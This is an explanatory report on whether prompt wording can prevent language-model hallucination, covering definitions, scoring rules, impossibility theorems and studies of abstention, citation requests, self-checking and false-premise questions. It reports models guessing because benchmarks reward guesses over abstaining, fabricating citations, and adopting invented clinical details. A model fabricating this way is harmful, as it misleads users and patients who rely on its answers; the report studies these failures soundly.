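# How far prompting can prevent hallucination in language models, and how detectable the remaining errors are

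## What counts as a hallucination, and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. To answer a question, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

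No step in that loop checks whether a statement is true. A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that the training text consists of fluent writing that isn't labeled true or false. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't infer a particular person's birthday that way. A model that never learned the date can still produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

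The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to answer. It may contain the user's question, a document, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that usually comes from the developer and precedes the user's message. Changing the prompt changes the text that the probabilities depend on, but not the weights. A prompt can therefore supply a missing fact or make "I don't know" a more probable reply than a guess, but it cannot retrieve from the weights a fact that the model never learned in training.

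Wording can also affect whether a model states a fact it has learned. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that small open models answered correctly and consistently under direct prompts, then asked them again in prompts with the same meaning but a different setting. Some of the answers turned wrong. To check that these errors differ from plain ignorance, they altered the models' internal activity directly, a technique called steering. This cut the errors by as much as 22% where the model had the right answer stored, and by less than 8% where it did not. The test used steering rather than prompting, but the result suggests that better wording is more likely to help when the model has the fact stored. When the model lacks the fact, a useful prompt supplies it or gets the model to decline to answer.

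### Factual and grounded

A hallucination is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by a source supplied in the prompt. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a person, a citation or a figure. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each fabricated a plausible but wrong title. DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated without fabricating when it counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because it misreported something real. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) similarly distinguishes fabricated entities from incorrect facts.

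The "or" in the definition joins two standards, and a statement can meet one without meeting the other. It is factual if it is true of the world, and grounded if the supplied document supports it. The older research used only the second standard. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. Its use for false statements in general came later.

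*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case in which the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998. The answer is factual but not grounded, because it doesn't match the supplied text. Copying 2001 would have made the answer grounded but wrong. Which answer counts as a failure depends on the task. A lawyer asking what is in a contract wants the contract's figure even if it is mistaken, while someone who just wants to know when Google was founded wants the correct year.

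Then there are true statements that the document neither contains nor contradicts. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had human annotators label unsupported material in summaries, and they kept a separate label, "benign", for additions that a reader would accept or even welcome because common knowledge or logic backs them. The choice to count these or not matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% when only clear and unwelcome cases counted. Adding the doubtful cases brought it to 62%, and adding the benign ones to 84%, which moved the model from fourth place among ten to joint seventh. (The rates are high because the test contains only summaries on which automatic checkers had disagreed.)

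Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify three things: the reference that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and the rule for conflicts between sources. In their opening example, the prompt includes a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world. Their definition is narrower than Bao's in one respect, because it counts only claims that are false according to the reference. They label a claim "unknown" if the reference doesn't settle it, so many of the benign additions would no longer count as hallucinations.

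*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination even more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data, and treats falsity as a separate problem. Under this definition, a model whose training stopped in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction. The distinction is useful because stale knowledge calls for newer information, while a model that invents things needs a different remedy. But outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and *HalluLens* itself has to assume that Wikipedia was part of it. The distinction also doesn't help someone who books a trip based on a stale answer. The broad definition seems more useful for studying what prompts can prevent.

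### One question, four responses

Suppose a prompt contains this short invented document:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It stands in Paris, near the Seine.

The question is when the tower opened. The table shows four possible responses and the marks each would get on three kinds of test. The first is a closed-book test, in which the model must answer using only what it learned in training. For this test, we assume that the model gives the same responses without the document. The second checks whether the document supports the response. The third gives credit for abstention, which means declining to answer, or replying that the answer is unknown or not in the document.

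| Response | Closed-book test | Groundedness test | Test that credits abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1889." | Correct | Grounded | +1 |
| "In 1899." | Wrong | Not grounded | −1 |
| "In 1889, the year Paris hosted a World's Fair." | Correct | Not grounded | +1 |
| "The document does not state the year." | Not attempted | Depends on the rules | 0 |

The World's Fair did take place in Paris that year, so a closed-book grader, who checks only the year, would accept the third response. A groundedness test can still fail it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), for example, fails a whole response for a single unsupported claim.

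The fourth response is a mistaken abstention, because the year is in the document. A checker that looks only for unsupported claims about the tower would pass it, although a stricter one might object that it misdescribes the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* deals with evasive replies by disqualifying any response that fails to address the request, even a fully grounded one. If the document had left out the year, "not stated" would be the right response, and "In 1889", though true, would be ungrounded.

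The last column uses the scoring from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. A correct answer gains a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. Under plain accuracy, the second and fourth responses would both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

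### Why one model has several hallucination rates

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, but benchmarks differ in which outputs they include in the total. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Bang and colleagues exclude questions the model declined to answer. Jackson and colleagues divide by all responses that were not fully correct, so their rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, uses nearly the same formula. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead changes the numerator, counting only answers the model gave when it should have abstained.

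Here is what happens if the four responses above are a model's entire output:

| Rule | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all responses (OpenAI) | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Wrong answers among attempted answers (Bang and colleagues) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Wrong answers among responses that were not correct (Jackson and colleagues) | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Ungrounded answers among attempted answers | 2 of 3 | 67% |
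| Answers where the model should have abstained (*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*) | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The zero is correct. The document contains the year, so abstaining would have been wrong, and the answer "In 1899" counts as an ordinary error.

Real models differ just as much. On the short factual questions in HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 83% of the time and GPT-4o only 4%. Of the answers they attempted, Llama got 48% wrong and GPT-4o 45%. Out of all questions, Llama gave a wrong answer to about 8% and GPT-4o to about 43%. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, the rates are roughly 9% and 91%. Llama's lower rates don't make it the better source of answers, because it got 9% of the questions right, against 53% for GPT-4o.

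*KGHaluBench* (2026) measured the same level of knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each matched the reference description in 38.8% of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%. Llama abstained in nearly all of its remaining responses.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A news item from DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, but the 54% accuracy and 88% rate it reports for Gemini 3 Pro Preview cannot be shares of the same total. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so its wrong answers come to about 40% of all questions. A low rate does not mean that a model knows much. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *All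 evaluations* lists LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with the third-lowest rate, 8%, which means that it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Results are clearest when reported as shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions. OpenAI does this for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The error rate fell by about two thirds, while accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

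Even a clearly defined hallucination rate covers only one kind of task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% on grounding and 31% on closed-book questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36% and 57%. Evidence that a prompt helps with one of these tasks therefore doesn't establish that it helps with the other.

### The instructions people try

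Five kinds of instruction come up again and again in attempts to prevent hallucination:

- Source restriction confines the model to the supplied text. One system prompt in the test by Cheng and colleagues reads: "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context."
- Permission to abstain tells the model that it may decline. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks the model to be clear when it does not know and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".
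- A request for sources asks for a citation or a quoted passage behind each claim.
- Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The written steps become part of the text on which the answer's tokens depend.
- Self-checking has the model review its own draft and correct it.

Source restriction is meant to prevent errors like the World's Fair response, where the model adds something from its training, and permission to abstain is meant to prevent guessing. The other three are meant to reduce errors of either kind. They also change what a reader sees, because a wrong answer may now come with a citation, a page of reasoning or a note that the model has checked it.

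Three questions remain. Does changing a prompt's wording lower the error rate, and how much of any drop comes from the model declining to answer? Do the remaining errors become easier or harder to notice, for readers and for detectors, which are programs that score outputs for signs of hallucination? How accurate are current models when the prompt includes the document that holds the answer?

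## Whether any prompt could remove fabrication entirely

A common argument holds that prompts can reduce fabrication but never eliminate it. It has three premises:

- A model trained to match its training text must make errors about arbitrary facts that the text mentions rarely or only once.
- A prompt that contains no new information cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.
- Training and scoring usually reward a guess over an abstention, so a model that lacks a fact tends to guess.

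According to this argument, if all three premises are true, no prompt can remove fabrication entirely. Theorems support the premise about rare facts, but only for models partway through their training. The conclusion is too strong, because a model can avoid fabricating by declining to answer.

### Why models err on facts they have rarely seen

An arbitrary fact is one that nobody could work out from other facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use the example of a person who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write sentences like that, so a good predictor of text has to treat them as likely. But a model that generates new ones from the same probabilities will mostly produce false ones.

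Kalai and colleagues generalised this idea by comparing two tasks, producing valid text and telling valid text from errors. Their theorem concerns base models. A base model has been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but not through post-training, in which developers turn it into an assistant. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. It states:

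> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the base model is an error.
- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and E is the set of plausible texts that are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise.
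- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the training source.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates it at least that often. If it rejects valid texts, it gives too little probability to things people write. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must lie on other rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can hold at most |V|/|E| of the missing probability, and the rest falls on errors.

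If one person's birthday never appears in the training data, and we exclude "I don't know" as a reply for now, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since the model accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

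The theorem's bound is meaningful only if δ is small, so a model with a large δ can avoid it. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts it accepts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would normally find that improvement.

### The singleton case

Most birthdays fall between this extreme and Einstein's, which appears many times in the training data. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training set contains ten birthday statements, with six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two strangers. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

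Alan Turing devised an estimate in which the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. In the example, about one in five further statements should concern someone who isn't in the training data. A calibrated base model assigns about that probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all the dates it produces for them will be wrong.

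Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

> err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because this version counts both the true date and "I don't know" as valid. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound depends on the amount of data as follows:

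| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | None |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The bound can't be much higher than this, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate. With 100 million examples, it answers at most 20.1% of questions wrongly. These figures assume that users ask about each person as often as questions about that person appear in the training data, so someone who asks mainly about obscure people can expect a higher error rate.

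The theorem doesn't explain invented citations, one of the most notorious kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references, because real books and articles usually appear in many places, such as library indexes and their authors' web pages. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop a theory of that kind. They treat a model as a store with too little room for all the random facts in its training data. Even with perfect data and training, the most efficient use of that space gives high confidence to some false statements.

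More data doesn't obviously help either. *Innovation* (2026) proves that, however large its training set, a model that gives some probability to statements it has never seen must hallucinate at a rate comparable to that probability. The version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that makes the same, weaker assumptions doesn't rule out zero hallucination once the training set is large enough.

### Why wording cannot fill the gap, and why models guess

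Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to prompts, and the result holds for any distribution of prompts. For example, a stranger's birthday doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question, so a polite, stern or very detailed request leaves the chance of a correct guess at 1 in 365. Wording can make the model more likely to decline, but not reliably. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates when asked for Kalai's birthday.

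Scoring helps explain this behaviour, because under plain accuracy even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing a hallucination.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. If the answers agreed, the first was kept. This reduced the errors of all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer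 who chose between versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject this remedy.

This premise describes current practice, which developers can change. For example, they could penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. But stating the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem in existing models. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models in the experiment would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

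### Abstention and finished models

The simplest counterexample to the argument is a prompt that tells the model to reply "I don't know" to everything. A model that obeys it never fabricates, so the conclusion can't be right as it stands, although the prompt is useless because the model never answers any questions.

A less extreme example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use it to argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their companion article for OpenAI explains that hallucination can be avoided because "language models can abstain when uncertain." The theorem doesn't rule out this program because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. People often write sentences that aren't in its database, and it gives them zero probability.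 Post-training can move an ordinary model in the same direction. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations, and they warn against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

Nearly everyone who writes prompts uses a post-trained model, so the lower bounds don't directly limit what those prompts can achieve. A narrower version of the argument still holds. If some questions concern facts that are in neither the model nor the prompt, no wording can get a correct answer to all of them, and the model has to abstain on some or get some wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes the same tradeoff between abstaining to avoid hallucination and guaranteeing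 an answer to a large range of questions.

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on whether it can tell which facts it has. A model that abstained exactly when it lacked the answer would lose only wrong guesses, but real models are less precise. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a 50-item test in which an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question on which they should have abstained. However, they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo still had a hallucination rate of 6%. With so few items, a model could also score zero even if its true hallucination rate were several percent.

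### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion without assuming calibration or rare facts. It defines a language model as any computable function, meaning a program that returns an output for every input text. A "ground truth" function gives the one correct output for each input, and the model hallucinates if it ever returns anything else.

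Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and list all possible questions in the same way. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, they define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later one.

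Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, and that chain-of-thought prompting can't eliminate the problem. Their conclusion holds for any fixed prompt, because a model together with a fixed prompt is just another computable function.

The proof's weak point is its definition of truth. It constructs a truth solely to contradict the models, and it doesn't show that the correct answers to everyday questions are like that. Nothing in it implies that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach. Their natural examples of problems outside it include listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, a list that doubles in length with each extra letter and has more than a million entries at n = 20. They also accept that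 a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets outside information from a database or a search engine.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million words fails on infinitely many questions, but people almost never ask them. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. They infer that when hallucinations cause trouble, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

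Their result is less encouraging than it sounds because it assumes nothing about patterns in the true answers, so "enough" data can mean data that covers nearly every question people will ask. A model lacks such data for strangers' birthdays. But Suzuki and colleagues seem right that we can learn very little from the diagonal argument about how often a chatbot will be wrong. The singleton theorem is more informative because it at least connects the error rate to something measurable in the training data.

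### Errors when the model already has the answer

None of this explains errors about a document in the prompt, because the argument assumes that a prompt adds no information, and here the prompt supplies what was missing. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, since anyone who can check answers against the source can filter out the bad ones. Models still make these errors, at rates given in a later section, so there must be other causes.

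One cause of errors is that a model can be badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", even though the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from tokens, because a model that receives "EEP" as a single unit doesn't receive its letters separately.

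Models can also fail to produce a fact they have stored. In the HACK study, Simhi and colleagues measured how often this happens in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model every question six times and treated it as having the fact only if all six answers were correct. Each model answered about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA correctly all six times, and about a third of those in Natural Questions, which was harder for these models.

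They then put the same questions into new prompts. Some asked for accuracy, some gave the user a persona, and some imitated ordinary requests. One described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The models had earlier answered every question correctly six times out of six, but with the new prompts they got 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions and 7–14% of the Natural Questions ones wrong.

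Requests for accuracy didn't prevent this. When given the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox. Across the three models, such prompts led to errors on 4–5% of the TriviaQA questions and 8–12% of those from Natural Questions.

These results suggest that six correct answers in one format don't guarantee a correct answer in another. They don't establish that asking for accuracy causes errors. The knowledge test showed the model three worked examples before each question, while the later prompts showed only one, and some of the new errors may come from that difference rather than the wording. The models are also small, and most of the tests used base versions.

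The errors also varied with the prompt. For any two types of prompt, only 29–47% of the questions that a model missed under at least one were missed under both. A different wording would therefore have corrected many of the answers, which is a reason for optimism about prompting. But none of the types eliminated the errors, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording to trust.

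Models also made some of these errors with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer. Depending on the model, the question set and the measure, 9–43% of the errors counted as certain. Of the remedies they tried, prompting methods, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, were the least effective against these confident errors. Such errors are a problem for any prompt that relies on a model to abstain when it is unsure.

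### A claim of complete elimination

The strongest claim that fabrication can be removed entirely comes from the company Acurai. In *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, Wood and Forbes (2024) report removing every hallucination from a set of document-grounded answers by rewriting the model's input. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses to questions that came with retrieved passages, and human annotators marked the errors in those responses.

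Wood and Forbes believe that models hallucinate when they confuse two similar noun phrases that refer to different things. One of their examples is a question about the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium. Their method has three steps:

- Split the question so that similar terms don't appear together. The example becomes four questions, one for each combination of metal and type of property.
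- Rewrite the passages as short, self-contained statements, and send each question only the statements that belong to it. The calcium questions get statements such as "Calcium melts at 840°C."
- Replace confusing names, citations and part numbers with placeholders, and restore the originals in the answer.

The strongest argument for this claim is that the method changes the information the model is given, whereas an instruction such as "be accurate" is only a request for better behaviour. The claim is also consistent with the theorems about rare facts, because the passages contained the answers. If the method works, it removes a cause of error that those theorems don't cover, without making the model abstain.

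But the evidence for it is thin. All 37 new responses in the test passed, and Wood and Forbes calculate a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the pass rate, so even on their figures the method could fail about one time in eleven. Annotators had marked all the original responses as conflicting with the passages. Wood and Forbes didn't test RAGTruth's other categories of error, or questions that the models had originally answered well, where rewriting might introduce new mistakes.

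They also didn't ask the original questions again without the rewriting. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the errors might have disappeared anyway. At least one item wasn't an error. Wood and Forbes note that an annotator had marked "late 18th century" as conflicting with "late 1700s", which means the same thing.

They counted any deviation from the passages as a hallucination, and did the judging themselves. This tests only whether answers are grounded in the passages. In their sample response, the model recommends resting an ice cube on the back of the neck and repeats a passage's claim that this can help cure colds. A strict judge could find even this response not fully grounded, because it says the technique has "been found to help" with thyroid symptoms, while the passage lists this only as a potential benefit.

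Wood and Forbes posted the questions and responses online so that others could check them. They say that their results apply only when the passages are factually correct, few in number and almost all relevant. They also say that other families of models still need testing. Each question in their test came with three passages, while some current systems send hundreds.

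## How the wording of a prompt raises or lowers the rate of fabrication

Wood and Forbes changed the information given to the model, but most attempts to prevent fabrication change only the instructions. Researchers have measured effects on the fabrication rate ranging from a drop of 57 percentage points to a rise of about 20. The largest drop comes from a test whose prompt contained false information.

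### Warnings about false details

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 standard clinical cases with one fabricated medical detail inserted. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a single mitigation prompt, an instruction intended to prevent this behaviour, lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. If 7.67% is a simple share of runs, there were at least 287 of them, the smallest number that produces that figure.

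A model may accept an invented detail even when it has enough medical knowledge to reject it. Real case notes rarely contain made-up conditions, so the most probable continuation of a case treats everything in it as true. A warning in the prompt makes an objection more probable. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a similar problem, in which models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests despite having the information needed to object.

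This explanation also suggests that the result won't carry over to every kind of fabrication. A warning can make the model use what it has learned to reject an invented disease, but a made-up birthday for a stranger doesn't conflict with anything it has learned. Not every cautious instruction would have worked on these cases, either. An instruction to rely only on the supplied text might encourage the error, because the invented detail is in the prompt and an answer that repeats it is grounded, though not factual.

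The adoption rate also doesn't measure how often the warning causes false alarms. A model that treated everything in a case as suspect would score 0% on this test, but it would also flag real conditions that are rare. To count these false alarms, researchers would need to run the same prompt on cases without an invented detail.

General instructions to be accurate have worked less well. They didn't prevent the errors in the HACK study, perhaps because they don't point to anything specific that might be wrong.

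Some developers combine a warning in the prompt with a software check. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system whose prompt supplies every number the model should mention and tells the model to introduce nothing else. A separate filter then rejects any text containing a number that isn't in the prompt. The filter catches an invented heart rate but not a misinterpretation of a real one.

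### Requests for sources

Another approach, a 2023 technique called "according to" prompting, adds a phrase such as "According to Wikipedia" to the question. In training text, such phrases usually come before a quotation or close paraphrase, so they should make similar text more probable in the answer. But the model doesn't look anything up. The phrase can help with passages the model has learned well, but the model can also follow it with a statement that has never appeared in Wikipedia.

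A prompt that asks for full citations gives a model more to fabricate. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 300 outputs from three models on neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and similar conditions. GPT-5.3 produced a citation with some inaccuracy in 69% of its outputs and an outright fabrication in 27%. The figures were 73% and 50% for Grok-4, and 23% and 8% for DeepSeek-V3. Topic also made a large difference, with Grok-4's rate of inaccuracy at 0% on one topic and 100% on others.

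Bad references are more common when the answer is wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the 159 right ones. They found fabricated or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones, or 33% of the answers checked. This overstates the rate for the whole exam, because wrong answers are overrepresented in the sample. If the right answers they checked were typical, the rate for the whole exam would be about 23%.

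Checking references can help identify wrong answers. Based on the same numbers, an answer with a bad reference would be wrong about 47% of the time across the whole exam, compared with 22% for all answers. But half of the wrong answers came with accurate references, so an accurate reference is weak evidence that an answer is right. These figures don't establish that asking for sources makes the answers more accurate.

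### Self-checking in stages

Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023, has a model check its own draft in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions, ideally in separate prompts that don't include the draft.
4. It revises the draft in light of the new answers.

Suppose the draft says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. The model writes the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", answers 1889 in a fresh prompt, and corrects the draft. The fresh prompt matters because the model is more likely to repeat 1899 if that year is in the prompt.

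The method can also help when the model has no stored answer. If the model guesses a stranger's birthday twice, the two dates will probably differ, and it can then remove the claim. This can also lose some correct answers, as in the SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues. Errors the model makes consistently are harder to catch this way, because the second answer agrees with the first.

Staged checking is also slow. Checking a draft's ten claims separately takes 13 model runs: one to write the draft, one to write the questions, ten to answer them and one to revise the draft.

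Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, tested a much simpler version that fits in a single prompt. They asked Qwen2.5 the 450 questions in HalluQA, many of which are meant to mislead. The plain prompt was "Please answer the following question". The longer prompt told the model to begin with its thought process and confidence level, cite relevant information, and make sure the answer matched the facts. Chen and Wang call this ReAct prompting, after a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching, but their prompt contains only instructions.

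With the plain prompt, 124 of the 450 responses (27.6%) contained hallucinations, compared with 101 (22.4%) with the longer one, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. If the two sets of responses came from separate groups of questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of 0.5 points to a drop of 10.8, so the longer prompt might have had no effect.

Because both prompts used the same questions, comparing the answers question by question gives a more precise estimate. Chen and Wang break down the responses that changed from wrong to right by topic, and every share is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits a total of 40. If 40 responses improved and total errors fell by 23, then 17 changed from right to wrong. The interval is then a drop of about 2 to 8 points. This makes a small benefit likely, but it also means the longer prompt introduced nearly one new error for every two it removed.

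The model's stated confidence didn't help identify the remaining errors. Chen and Wang found a correlation of 0.009 between stated confidence and answer quality, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Checks against outside information don't depend on what the model has stored. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites results for another medical system, MedROAD V2, in which requiring verification by web search reduced the hallucination rate from roughly 10% to 3%, though responses took three to five times as long. A prompt can instruct a model to search, but the improvement then comes from both the instruction and the pages the model finds.

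### Questions that assume something false

The invented detail in the clinical cases is a false premise, a false statement treated as true in a prompt. False premises are useful for testing because the right response is to correct the user, and any answer that accepts the premise is wrong.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, takes many of its questions from satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan. The paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement, with a code name, between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

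Leaving necessary information out of a prompt can also lead a model to fabricate. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) describes a test in which a software tool needs a person's first name, surname and age, but the user gives only the names. The model should ask for the age, but it may invent one. In Phare, omitting a required value reduced accuracy on such requests more than any other change Le Jeune and colleagues tried.

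Newer models show these failures too. The follow-up *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at rejecting false claims when a user asked about them directly, but had no statistical advantage when the question assumed something false.

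Programmers encounter a version of this problem when they ask for a package, which is ready-made code that can be installed by name from a public registry. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named packages that don't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. Across 17 models with downloadable weights, 54% of responses contained code based on something nonexistent or impossible, 31% were refusals, and the remaining 15% gave a valid answer in some other way, such as by correcting a misspelled name.

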